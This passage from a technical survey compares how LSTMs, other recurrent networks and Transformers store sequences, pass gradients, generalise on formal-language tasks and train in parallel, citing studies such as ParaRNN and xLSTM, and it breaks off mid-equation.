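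### A memory that ordinary readers cannot decode

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found such a dense code in GRUs that read up to nine random symbols from a 30-symbol alphabet and then repeated them. Networks with 48 to 1,024 units all solved the task with 95% to 100% accuracy.

To find out where a network stored each symbol, Csordás and colleagues copied part of its hidden state from one sequence into another and checked whether the right symbol changed in the output. This worked every time with 1,024 units and 91% of the time with 512. These networks used a separate part of the hidden state for each position in the sequence, although nothing in the training required it. With 48 or 64 units, the method never worked.

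The small networks stored every symbol in the same part of the hidden state but at different scales. If the scale fell by a factor of ten at each position, for example, the sequence a, b, c would become

$$
v_a + 0.1\,v_b + 0.01\,v_c ,
$$

where $v_a$ is the vector for a, and so on. The largest term determines the output, so the network writes a. It then receives a as its next input and subtracts $v_a$, which leaves b as the largest term. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network removes one layer at a time. Siegelmann and Sontag's Turing-complete network keeps its stack in a similar way, with deeper symbols in smaller digits.

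Neither linear nor multilayer readers could recover the sequence from the 64-unit network all at once, but a reader designed to remove the representation's layers one by one was 98% accurate. A failed reader therefore does not prove that information is missing or that the network can't use it. This applies less directly to the latent setting, where Shi and colleagues trained the readers together with the network, which rewarded it for storing the stack in a readable form. Still, it may help explain how the LSTM could predict words well when its readers could not recover the stack. Csordás and colleagues did not test LSTMs, but they expect LSTMs to use similar codes. They also note that an onion representation works for reading a sequence in order or in reverse, but not for fetching an arbitrary item.

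### Looking up the stack instead of storing it

A Transformer can match brackets without putting a whole stack into one vector. Yao and colleagues construct a two-layer Transformer that does this. Its first layer averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, much as Pérez and colleagues' network tracks its head. At position $i$ the average is $d_i/i$, where $d_i$ is the nesting depth. Normalisation then turns this fraction into a unit vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ that points in a different direction for each depth.

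The second layer finds the last bracket still open. For a maximum depth of $D$ and a text of $n$ tokens, the score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$
20D^2\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j) + \frac{j}{n} + 2\,o_j ,
$$

where $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The first term favours tokens at the same depth, the last favours opening brackets, and the middle term chooses the most recent of these. After ([], the depth is 1, and the only opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one, so the next closing bracket must be round.

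Each token's vector contains only its bracket type, position and depth, so the width does not have to grow with the number of open brackets, though the precision has to grow with $\log n$. The key-value cache already keeps each bracket in a separate entry. Training has to find the lookup rule, but unlike LSTM training, it does not have to find a way to arrange several brackets in one vector. This may be why the Transformers lost less than the LSTM in Shi and colleagues' latent setting.

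Trained Transformers do rely on such lookups. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that the nesting depth was easy to recover from a trained Transformer's vectors, but removing the directions that encoded it barely changed the model's behaviour. Blocking attention to the bracket at the top of the stack, however, made its performance collapse.

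Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found a similar contrast between the two architectures on a counting task. The models read between 1 and 20 items, then had to produce the same number of response tokens. LSTMs and GRUs kept a running count that rose with each item and fell with each response. In a 20-unit LSTM, copying the direction that encoded the count from one sequence into another produced the expected output 82.6% of the time. Copying the two units that visibly followed the count worked only 39.9% of the time, so the count was well organised but spread across units.

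Two-layer Transformers without positional encoding solved the same task by recounting the tokens at every step. When Grant and colleagues replaced the latest token's first-layer vector with one from another sequence, the models' behavior did not change, because the earlier tokens still determined the count.

Larger Transformers can also learn a stack-like code. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) studied Pythia-1B, a language model trained on ordinary text and source code, and found that a 24-dimensional part of its internal vectors encoded whether each stack level was occupied and by which type of bracket. Removing this part from the components that wrote to it cut accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. Pythia-1B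 had therefore learned and used this code without the supervision that Shi and colleagues gave their models. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a Transformer that similarly learned to use the vectors passed between its layers as an addressable memory for variables in computer programs.

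## Is a Transformer easier to train by gradient descent?

Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly making small changes to the weights, using the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Transformers are easier to train in one respect, because attention gives the gradient a direct path to any earlier token, whereas in an LSTM the gradient must pass back through every token in between. But LSTMs learn some tasks from far fewer examples than Transformers, so neither architecture is easier to train on everything.

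### The path back to an earlier token

To learn that a token at step $s$ matters for a prediction at step $t$, a recurrent network needs a gradient that reflects how the state at $s$ affected the state at $t$. That effect is a product with one factor for every step in between:

$$
\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_s} = \prod_{k=s+1}^{t} \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}} .
$$

The product explodes if the factors are mostly larger than 1 and vanishes if they are mostly smaller. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) proposed a simple remedy for explosion called clipping, which scales the gradient down whenever it gets too large.

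Vanishing gradients are harder to fix because reliable memory causes them. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, studied a single unit with the update $x_t = \tanh(w x_{t-1} + u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the input. With $w = 1.25$ and no input, the unit settles at about 0.71 or −0.71, so it can store one bit. Near either value, any small disturbance shrinks to 62% of its size at each step, which protects the bit from noise. The gradient shrinks by the same factor, so only 0.007% of it is left after 20 steps. Bengio and colleagues proved that any recurrent network that stores bits in this way is either easily disturbed by noise or has gradients that vanish exponentially.

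The LSTM was Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's answer to this problem. Its cell state follows $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$. With the gates and the candidate held fixed, the derivative of each entry of $c_t$ with respect to its previous value is just the forget gate, so along the cell state

$$
\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_s} = \prod_{k=s+1}^{t} f_k .
$$

(The full gradient has further terms, because the gates and the candidate also depend on the previous output.) The 1997 version had no forget gate, so every factor was exactly 1, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that it could learn across gaps of more than 1,000 steps. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, added the gate, which allowed gradients to decay again:

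| Forget gate at every step | Gradient left after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ | $10^{-301}$ |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A sigmoid gate outputs 0.5 when its input is zero. Unless the forget gate's bias starts high, an LSTM therefore has to learn to keep the gate open before distant errors can affect what it stores.

In attention, the output at position $t$ is a weighted sum of values, $\sum_s \alpha_{ts} v_s$. Its derivative with respect to $v_s$ is the attention weight $\alpha_{ts}$, however far apart positions $s$ and $t$ are. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens passes back 0.001 of the gradient to each. That is about 23 times as much as an LSTM with its forget gate at 0.99 passes back over 1,000 steps. Training can then raise the weight on the useful tokens. The gradient still has to pass through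 the Transformer's layers, but the number of layers does not depend on the distance between the tokens.

### Long memories are sensitive to small changes in the weights

Zucchet and Orvieto (2024) argue in *Recurrent neural networks* that recurrent networks would be hard to train even if gradients never vanished or exploded. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so a small change to one weight affects every update. The longer the network's memory, the more of these effects add up in its state. Zucchet and Orvieto call this the curse of memory.

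Their simplest example is a single number that follows $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$. If the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$
\mathbb{E}[h_t^2] = \frac{1}{1-\lambda^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{dh_t}{d\lambda}\right)^{2}\right] = \frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3} .
$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the memory ten times as long. The typical size of the state grows from 7 to 22, but its typical sensitivity to $\lambda$ grows from about 500 to about 16,000. A training step that is safe for the shorter memory can therefore be far too large for the longer one.

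The LSTM's gates reduce this problem. The forget gate $f$ corresponds to $\lambda$, but training adjusts the input to its sigmoid, whose slope is $f(1-f)$. That slope falls from 0.0099 to 0.001 as the gate goes from 0.99 to 0.999, so sensitivity to the gate's input rises only from 5 to 16. If the input gate also scales the inputs down enough to keep the state the same size, sensitivity is about 0.7 at both gate values. This calculation treats the gates as constant, but in a real LSTM they change with the text.

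Zucchet and Orvieto also measured gradients in untrained networks reading ordinary sentences. In GRUs, the size of the gradients did not depend on the length of the memory, and preliminary tests on LSTMs showed the same trends. The curse of memory therefore explains the difficulties of simpler recurrent networks better than it explains those of LSTMs.

### Functions of a few bits

Architectures also differ in which functions they tend to learn when several fit the training data. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compares Transformers and LSTMs on two versions of parity, using 40-bit strings. The answer depends on all 40 bits in full parity, but on only four in sparse parity. Those four are always at the same positions, and the model has to discover which of the 91,390 possible sets of four positions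 is the right one.

Each model trained on 30,000 strings. LSTMs learned full parity easily, while Transformers struggled even to fit the training data. On sparse parity, Transformers generalised well. LSTMs got every training string right but did little better than guessing on new ones, so they had memorised the training set. Lack of memory cannot explain the LSTMs' failure to generalise, since an automaton needs only about 80 states to track its position and the parity of the four relevant bits. For strings of 20 bits, both architectures learned both tasks.

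Transformers also coped better with wrong labels. When Bhattamishra and colleagues flipped between 5% and 20% of the training labels for sparse parity, Transformers still classified new strings correctly, and their training accuracy levelled off at the share of labels that were right. With 10% of labels wrong, they also learned all ten random functions in a set, each of which depended on five of 50 bits. LSTMs fitted the wrong labels as well as the right ones, and their accuracy on new strings stayed below 75%.

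The proposed explanation is sensitivity, the average number of input bits that change the output when flipped individually. It is 40 for full parity on 40 bits but only four for the sparse version. To see which functions the two architectures tend towards, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both until they fitted all of 1,000 randomly labelled strings. The Transformers consistently learned less sensitive functions. However, Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that this bias does not directly explain the sparse parity results, and they do not know why the LSTMs memorised.

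A bias towards insensitive functions can also hurt learning. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) tested both architectures with noise in the input bits instead of the labels. LSTMs generally failed, while Transformers learned some functions but not others. The paper attributes the Transformers' failures to their bias towards low sensitivity.

### Why full parity is hard for a Transformer

Hahn and Rofin trace the difficulty to layer normalisation, a standard component that subtracts the mean from a vector's entries and divides them by their standard deviation. In a long text, one token has only a tiny effect on an attention head's output, so a Transformer that computes parity has to amplify tiny differences. Layer normalisation can enlarge differences of about 0.001 between a vector's entries about a thousandfold. But then a change in the weights that shifts those entries by 0.001 can change the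 answer.

Larger weights can replace some of the amplification. Hahn and Rofin proved that, for parity, a combined measure of weight size and amplification must grow roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the length of the string. For majority, or for reporting the first bit, their bound on average amplification does not grow with $n$.

Hahn and Rofin trained Transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, then made small random changes to the weights and measured how much the outputs moved. For parity, the outputs moved more as the strings got longer. For majority, the first bit and the average of the bits, the outputs moved far less, and string length made little difference. When a Transformer learned parity on 25 bits, its loss fell suddenly and its sensitivity to changes in the weights rose sharply at the same time.

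Writing out the running parity removes the difficulty, because each new result depends only on the previous result and one more bit. Transformers trained this way remained insensitive to small weight changes even at lengths of around 300. The theorem covers only encoders on very long inputs. It shows which solutions are fragile but does not prove that gradient descent must fail to find them.

### Strings longer than those in training

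Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, tested length generalisation on 27 formal languages. They generally trained small models on strings of up to 50 symbols. After each symbol, the model had to predict which symbols could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. The table shows the share of strings each model got right.

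| Language | Transformer, training lengths | Transformer, longer strings | LSTM, training lengths | LSTM, longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 68.7% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Repetitions of abab | 100% | 5.4% | 100% | 100% |
| One bracket type, nested at most two deep | 74.6% | 3.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Two bracket types, each balanced separately | 100% | 93.0% | 100% | 100% |
| $a^n b^n c^n$ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

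The Transformers in the last two rows had a causal mask but no positional encoding, and the longer strings used to test them had 101 to 150 symbols. Adding positional encodings made their results on longer strings much worse, probably because those strings included positions absent from training.

Strangely, Transformers did well on brackets nested to any depth but badly when the depth could not exceed two. This is because attention takes averages. As in Yao and colleagues' construction, a head can compute the nesting depth divided by the length, which is above zero if any bracket is still open. When Bhattamishra and colleagues examined a trained Transformer, its attention was spread evenly and its output had a correlation of about 0.99 with this fraction. But the fraction is 1 after one, two or three opening brackets in a row, so a Transformer without positional encoding cannot detect when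 the depth limit has been reached. With positional encoding it can, but the solution it learns does not work on longer strings.

Delétang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger experiment with 20,910 models and 15 tasks. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, tested on strings of 41 to 500, and counted a task as solved if the best run got at least 90% of output symbols right. LSTMs solved five tasks and Transformers two. On simple modular arithmetic, where guessing scores 20%, the LSTM scored 100% and the Transformer 24.2%. Both did badly on most of the harder tasks. On reversing a string, for example, where guessing scores 50%, the LSTM scored 60.9% and the Transformer 62.3%.

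Some of the Transformers' failures depend on details that researchers can change. Delétang and colleagues' best Transformer scored only 52.8% on duplicating a string, but Jelassi and colleagues later got a Transformer with a specially designed positional encoding to copy long strings.

### How many examples each one needs

Length generalisation would matter less if training data covered every length a model will be used on. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) therefore tested models on the same lengths used in training and searched for the smallest training set that was enough. Their study, which took more than 200,000 training runs, compared a six-layer Transformer with a one-layer LSTM on adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. When that number is 2, the task is parity. The table shows how many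 strings of 2 to 10 bits each model needed to learn parity.

| What the model learned to output | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer only | 549 | 21 |
| All running results, after reading the whole string | 198 | 692 |
| The running result at each bit | 313 | 4 |

Only 2,044 such strings exist, so the Transformer needed more than a quarter of them when trained on final answers alone. With strings of up to 20 bits, it did not learn from final answers, while the LSTM needed 64 examples. These numbers are for the best of 15 runs at each training-set size, so a typical run may need more.

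The LSTM did worse than the Transformer only when it had to write the running results after reading the whole string. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that memory was the obstacle, because the LSTM then had to recall the string from the beginning. The form of chain of thought that helps a Transformer can therefore make the same problem harder for an LSTM.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured whether learning one length helps with another. They divided the total number of examples needed to train a separate model for each length by the number needed to train one model on all the lengths together. A ratio above 1 means that learning one length helps with others. For remainders after division by 5, the ratio was well above 1 for the LSTM, except when the LSTM wrote its running results at the end. For the Transformer, the ratio was about 1 or lower, and it was only 0.28 with a chain of thought,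 which means that training separate Transformers took about a quarter of the data needed to train one on all the lengths.

Two other papers support this. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) reports that a Transformer trained to track rearrangements of three objects learned its training sequences but failed on new ones, while two nonlinear RNNs succeeded on sequences of 1,000 updates. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes a Transformer that also passes a state from each token to the next. When tracking swaps among five objects, it was 97% accurate on sequences eight times longer than those in training, while an ordinary Transformer scored below 1%. Passing the state on only once every four tokens reduced accuracy on 64 updates from 100% to 20%, so the model needed to update its state at every token.

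### Does ordinary text suit the Transformer?

In these experiments, LSTMs learn most easily when the same rule updates a small state at every token. Transformers do best when the answer depends on a few tokens or on overall counts. Ordinary text seems to suit Transformers better. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that practical language tasks usually have low sensitivity. For example, whether a film review is positive often depends on a handful of words.

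But the evidence that this explains the Transformer's advantage is weak. In the sparse parity experiments, the relevant bits were always in the same places, whereas the important words in a review can be anywhere. When Bhattamishra and colleagues tried similar tasks with strings of varying length, LSTMs and Transformers did about equally well. Transformers trained on real film reviews also did not learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs did.

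Radford and colleagues' 2018 results also fit this explanation poorly. Their Transformer barely beat their LSTM on sentiment, where changing one word seldom changes the answer, but did much better at judging grammar, where changing one word often does. A bias towards simple functions should also help at every position in a text, yet Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs matched Transformers on early tokens and fell behind only on later ones.

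A gap that widens with distance could arise because gradients reach distant tokens more easily through attention, or because the LSTM has lost the information. Comparing the two architectures cannot separate these causes, since attention provides both a short path for gradients and a record of every token. Boesch and Wee's results with small linear RNNs are clearer evidence that training can be the obstacle, because changing only the training data fixed the networks' recall.

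## How much of the advantage comes from parallel training?

An LSTM has to process a training text one token at a time, while a Transformer can process every token at once. When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer in 2017, they called this sequential processing a fundamental constraint on recurrent networks. It made large LSTMs slow and expensive to train, but it does not directly explain why Transformers also did better when both were trained on the same amount of text. In 2025, researchers at Apple found a way to train simplified LSTMs in parallel, and at 7 billion parameters these models predicted text slightly better than a Transformer.

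### Waiting for the previous token

During training, the whole text is available from the start. A Transformer layer computes its queries, keys and values from the layer below, so a graphics processor (GPU) can compute them for all positions in one large matrix multiplication. In a Transformer with 32 layers, only the 32 layers have to run one after another, however long the text is. In an LSTM, each hidden state $h_t$ depends on $h_{t-1}$, so a text of 2,048 tokens requires 2,048 updates in a row.

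Only part of an LSTM layer's computation is sequential. The products of the $U$ matrices with the token vectors do not depend on the previous state, so a GPU can compute them for all tokens at once. The products of the $W$ matrices with $h_{t-1}$, about half of the layer's multiplications, have to be computed one token at a time.

A modern GPU has about 10,000 cores, and Gonzalez (2026) explains in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* that a long chain of small steps leaves many of them idle. Training on many texts at once keeps more cores busy, but Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that memory limits how many long texts fit into one batch. With 256 texts of 2,048 tokens each, an LSTM layer can update 256 states at a time, while a Transformer layer can work on all 524,288 tokens at once.

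The Transformer loses this advantage when it generates text, because it has to write each token before it can process the next. It also has to read a growing cache, whereas an LSTM's work per token stays the same.

### More from each token, or more tokens?

A Transformer might do better because it learns more from each token, or because it processes more tokens for the same time and money. Parallel training directly explains only the second advantage, but Kaplan and colleagues' Transformers also learned more from each token, since they reached a lower loss than LSTMs trained on the same text. Gundlach and colleagues measured compute in arithmetic operations, not hours, so the 8-fold to 29-fold disadvantage they found for LSTMs does not include time lost to idle hardware.

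Slow training may still have contributed indirectly, by making it hard to find out whether large, deep recurrent networks learn more from each token than small, shallow ones. The LSTMs in both studies were small or shallow, and Stanić and colleagues left out the ordinary LSTM because it was too slow.

### Why linear updates are easier to parallelise

A linear RNN avoids most of the waiting. Suppose its state is a single number with the update $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$. Two updates in a row give

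$$
h_{t+1} = (a_{t+1}a_t)\,h_{t-1} + (a_{t+1}b_t + b_{t+1}),
$$

which is again one multiplication and one addition. A computer can therefore merge the updates in rounds, two at a time, as the circuit for following five objects does. This method, called a parallel scan, takes 11 rounds for 2,048 tokens. It does not work for an LSTM, because applying one $\tanh$ to the result of another does not simplify to a formula of the same size.

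Gonzalez traces these ideas to the ILLIAC IV, a parallel computer designed in the 1960s to have 256 processors. Stone published an early form of the parallel scan for it in 1973. Two years later, Hyafil and Kung proved that parallel processors can speed up linear recursions but in general cannot speed up a broad class of nonlinear ones.

### The price of sequential power

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a modern version of this contrast. It measures how deep a circuit must be to do a network's computation when each gate takes only a few inputs.

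Their main example is a path through a graph. The input is a start node, a target node and a list of one-way connections. Each node has at most one outgoing connection, which always leads to a higher-numbered node, and the list is sorted by the node each connection leaves. Suppose the list is 1→3, 2→4, 3→6, 4→5, and the question is whether 1 leads to 6. A recurrent network only has to store the current node, which takes about $\log n$ bits. It moves from 1 to 3, ignores 2→4, moves to 6 and ignores 4→5.

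A parallel circuit can split the list into blocks, but the node at which the path enters each block is not known in advance, so the circuit has to compute where every possible node would lead. Joining two blocks means looking up entries in a table of up to $n$ nodes, which takes a depth of about $\log n$. There are about $\log n$ rounds of joining, so the total depth is about $\log^2 n$. When a circuit follows only five objects, its tables have a fixed size, so each round takes constant depth.

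The table lists the resulting depths without constant factors. The function $\log^* n$ grows very slowly, and Merrill and colleagues give its value as 3 for texts of these lengths.

| Network | Depth | 64,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | $\log n$ | 16 | 20 | None |
| Linear RNN | $\log n \cdot \log^* n$ | About 48 | About 60 | None |
| Nonlinear RNN, logarithmic precision | $\log^2 n$ | 256 | 400 | L has no shallower circuits |
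| Nonlinear RNN, polynomial precision | More than any fixed power of $\log n$ | – | – | NC ≠ P |

A nonlinear RNN with logarithmic precision therefore seems to need 16 to 20 times the depth of a Transformer. But a depth of 400 is still far less than a million steps, so the theory does not imply that such a network must read one token at a time. However, the circuit is not a practical way to train the network, because its tables must cover every state the network could be in. The theorems also concern networks that apply a small feed-forward network at each step, not LSTMs specifically.

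The assumptions in the last column are about the limits of parallel computing. L is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve with logarithmic memory. Circuits of depth $\log^2 n$ can solve every problem in L, and the assumption about L is that substantially shallower circuits can't solve some of them. NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a depth of some fixed power of $\log n$, and the assumption about NC is that it doesn't contain every problem in P.

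As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have settled either question. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered a different question about L in October, with a proof that removes the need for randomness in computations with logarithmic memory. No title in the theory list of *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) concerns the circuit depth of L or whether NC equals P. Experts disagree about how soon AI will settle the field's larger questions. On November 25, Aaronson expected a proof of P ≠ NP before long, while Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), did not expect to live to see one. A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself show that NC ≠ P.

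Merrill and colleagues also trained networks on the path problem, using 70,000 examples with graphs of up to 100 nodes. They compared a nonlinear RNN, a Transformer and three linear RNNs: Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7. All five did well on new graphs of up to 100 nodes, but only the nonlinear RNN stayed almost perfect on graphs of 101 to 300 nodes.

This matches the order the theory predicts, but the theory does not specify the size at which the other networks must fail. They could all handle graphs of 100 nodes, so their failures on larger graphs may be due to the solutions training found, as with parity. On a second task, multiplying a long series of 3 × 3 matrices, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 did about as well as the nonlinear RNN, and the Transformer and Mamba did worse. So some linear RNNs can do a good deal of sequential computation and still train in parallel.

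### Solving for all the states at once

Newton's method offers a practical way to run a nonlinear RNN in parallel. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, used it to train language models, building on work from 2023 and 2024. Instead of computing the states in order, they treat all of them as unknowns in one system of equations. If the update is $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ and the text has $L$ tokens, the system is

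$$
h_t - f(h_{t-1}, x_t) = 0 \qquad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, L .
$$

The method starts with a guess for every state, which Danieli and colleagues obtain by applying the update as if the previous state were zero. It then computes two things at every position at the same time. One is the error $r_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t) - h_t$, the amount by which the guesses violate the equation. The other is the Jacobian $J_t$, a matrix that describes how a small change in $h_{t-1}$ would change the result of the update. The correction to each state is

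$$
\delta_t = J_t\,\delta_{t-1} + r_t .
$$

This is a linear recurrence, so a parallel scan can compute all the corrections. The method adds them to the guesses and repeats until the errors are negligible.

For example, take the one-number network $h_t = \tanh(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0:

| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 0.7616 | 0 | 0.7616 | 0 |
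| After one iteration | 0.7616 | 0.3634 | 0.8379 | 0.3965 |
| After two iterations | 0.7616 | 0.3634 | 0.8280 | 0.3919 |
| Computed in order | 0.7616 | 0.3634 | 0.8280 | 0.3919 |

Newton's method always reaches the right states after as many iterations as there are tokens, but running that many would save no time. Danieli and colleagues' networks needed just three iterations, both before and after training. For 2,048 tokens, three scans of 11 rounds each replace 2,048 steps. Computing the gradients takes one more scan, because that calculation is already linear. Their code ran the networks up to 665 times as fast as processing the tokens in order.

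The method converges quickly if the network is stable, meaning that small differences between states die out. Gonzalez proved that the number of iterations then grows only with the logarithm of the text's length $n$. If small differences grow, the method is too slow to be useful. Each iteration is a scan of logarithmic depth, so a stable network takes about $\log^2 n$ steps in total, the same as Merrill and colleagues' estimate for nonlinear RNNs with logarithmic precision.

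### Recurrent models with 7 billion parameters

Danieli and colleagues trained adapted versions of the LSTM and GRU, called ParaLSTM and ParaGRU, at four sizes. They compared them with a Transformer and with Mamba2, a linear RNN. At each size, all four models were trained on the same number of tokens from SlimPajama, a large text dataset, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. The table shows their perplexities.

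| Parameters | Training tokens | Transformer | ParaLSTM | ParaGRU | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 10.5 billion | 17.00 | 18.40 | 18.56 | 16.49 |
| 1 billion | 28.8 billion | 12.90 | 13.11 | 13.20 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 57.7 billion | 10.97 | 10.87 | 10.92 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 138.4 billion | 9.55 | 9.16 | 9.19 | 8.62 |

The Transformer did better than both nonlinear RNNs at the two smaller sizes and worse at the two larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite trend for small, one-layer LSTMs, which fell further behind as compute grew. Because the models were trained on the same number of tokens, the result also shows that a recurrent network can learn as much from each token as a Transformer, at least as measured by perplexity.

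The 7-billion-parameter models also took standard multiple-choice tests. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Test | Transformer | ParaLSTM | ParaGRU | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 34.30 | 37.46 | 39.68 | 40.02 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 62.98 | 62.47 | 65.85 | 69.78 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 40.00 | 42.20 | 42.20 | 42.20 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 61.48 | 57.70 | 61.40 | 65.19 |
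| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 74.97 | 75.19 | 76.66 | 76.66 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 23.12 | 25.31 | 25.29 | 26.61 |

ParaLSTM beat the Transformer on four of the six tests, but the MMLU scores mean little, since guessing would give 25%. Lower perplexity did not always lead to better answers. At 2.9 billion parameters, ParaLSTM had a slightly lower perplexity than the Transformer but scored 26.8% on OpenBookQA, against the Transformer's 36.8%.

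The Transformer also remained faster to train. At 7 billion parameters, each training step took 520 milliseconds, compared with 613 for ParaGRU and 715 for ParaLSTM. With the same training time, ParaLSTM would have processed about 27% fewer tokens, and Danieli and colleagues do not report whether it would still have outperformed the Transformer.

The result is striking given how little ParaLSTM can store. Its 32 layers carry forward 262,144 numbers in total, as many as a standard Transformer of the same width and depth caches for a single token. But models with similar perplexity can differ greatly in retrieval, as Jelassi and colleagues' phone-book test showed. Danieli and colleagues tested associative recall only in one-layer models, on sequences of 100 symbols.

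### Are the simplified cells still LSTMs?

ParaLSTM differs from the standard LSTM in ways that could make it weaker. For a state of 4,096 numbers, an ordinary Jacobian has almost 17 million entries per token, and a scan has to multiply many of these matrices together. Danieli and colleagues avoided this computation by using diagonal matrices to multiply the previous state. In the forget gate, for example, $W_f h_{t-1}$ becomes $w_f \odot h_{t-1}$. Each unit's update then depends only on the input and that unit's own past. The units exchange information only in the feed-forward networks between layers.

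This rules out some of the LSTM's known solutions within a single layer. For example, in the hand-built LSTM that keeps a stack, each slot's gates have to read the other slots to find the top. ParaLSTM also sets the input gate to $1 - f_t$, so with the usual $\tanh$ candidate it, like a GRU, can't count by adding one at each step.

Research on linear RNNs suggests that the loss of mixing matters for state tracking. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) shows that one diagonal linear layer can track updates whose order does not matter. More layers make some order-dependent tasks possible, but no number of layers is enough to track every rearrangement of five objects. Two-layer models rarely learned to track three objects on sequences longer than those in training, although they can in theory. These limits do not automatically apply to ParaLSTM, because its updates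 are nonlinear. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* notes that a single nonlinear layer can track five objects, but this result is for nonlinear RNNs in general, whose units can mix.

Danieli and colleagues' own tests only partly answer the objection. One-layer ParaLSTM and ParaGRU models scored 100% on parity, while the Transformer and Mamba2 scored close to chance. But parity needs only one bit of memory, so it does not test mixing between units. The researchers also had to remove a limit on the size of the recurrent weights for this task, because the limit made parity harder to learn. They trained the language models with an even stricter limit, so the parity result may not carry over.

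For predicting text, the objection makes the result more impressive, since the cells matched a Transformer despite having less freedom than the original LSTM. But the recurrent cell may not be the only reason they matched it. Each block also contained a feed-forward network like a Transformer's, plus a short convolution (which mixes each token with its recent neighbours) and a gated normalisation, both taken from Mamba. Without the added components, the one-layer models could not solve the recall tasks. The experiment therefore shows that slow training is no longer a reason to exclude nonlinear RNNs from large language models, but it does not show that the 1997 LSTM would have matched the Transformer if it had run faster.

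Other researchers are trying to keep richer updates without giving up parallel training. *Fixed-Point RNNs* (2025) restores mixing in linear RNNs by repeatedly running a diagonal one until its states settle. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* (2026) combines states in a hierarchy instead of a chain, which avoids Newton's method and its need for fast convergence. Nonlinear networks whose state is a matrix are harder to parallelise. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) derives a parallel Newton method for one such network but runs the network token by token in its experiments. *ParaTTT* (2026) notes that M²RNN, another such network, also trains sequentially.

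## Do redesigned recurrent networks catch up with Transformers?

Since 2024, researchers have built several recurrent networks that predict ordinary text as well as Transformers of similar size or training compute, as measured by average loss. But these networks are still worse at retrieving exact details from earlier text, so developers often combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers.

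ParaLSTM showed how well an LSTM-like network with a small state can do when it trains in parallel. Other redesigns test other explanations for the LSTM's disadvantage by changing the state or the rule for updating it. For example, if a larger state closes the gap, the small state was probably part of the cause.

### A gate that can overwrite

In *xLSTM* (2024), Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, including the LSTM's co-inventor Hochreiter, tried to repair the LSTM's weaknesses one at a time. One weakness was that the LSTM has trouble replacing a stored value. In their test, a network received a reference vector, then a series of other vectors with a value attached to each, and had to return the value attached to the vector closest to the reference. The network has to replace its stored value whenever a closer match arrives, and the LSTM struggled to do so.

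Their first new cell, the sLSTM, has an input gate that is an exponential instead of a sigmoid, so it can be far larger than 1. In the notation of *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026), each memory entry follows

$$
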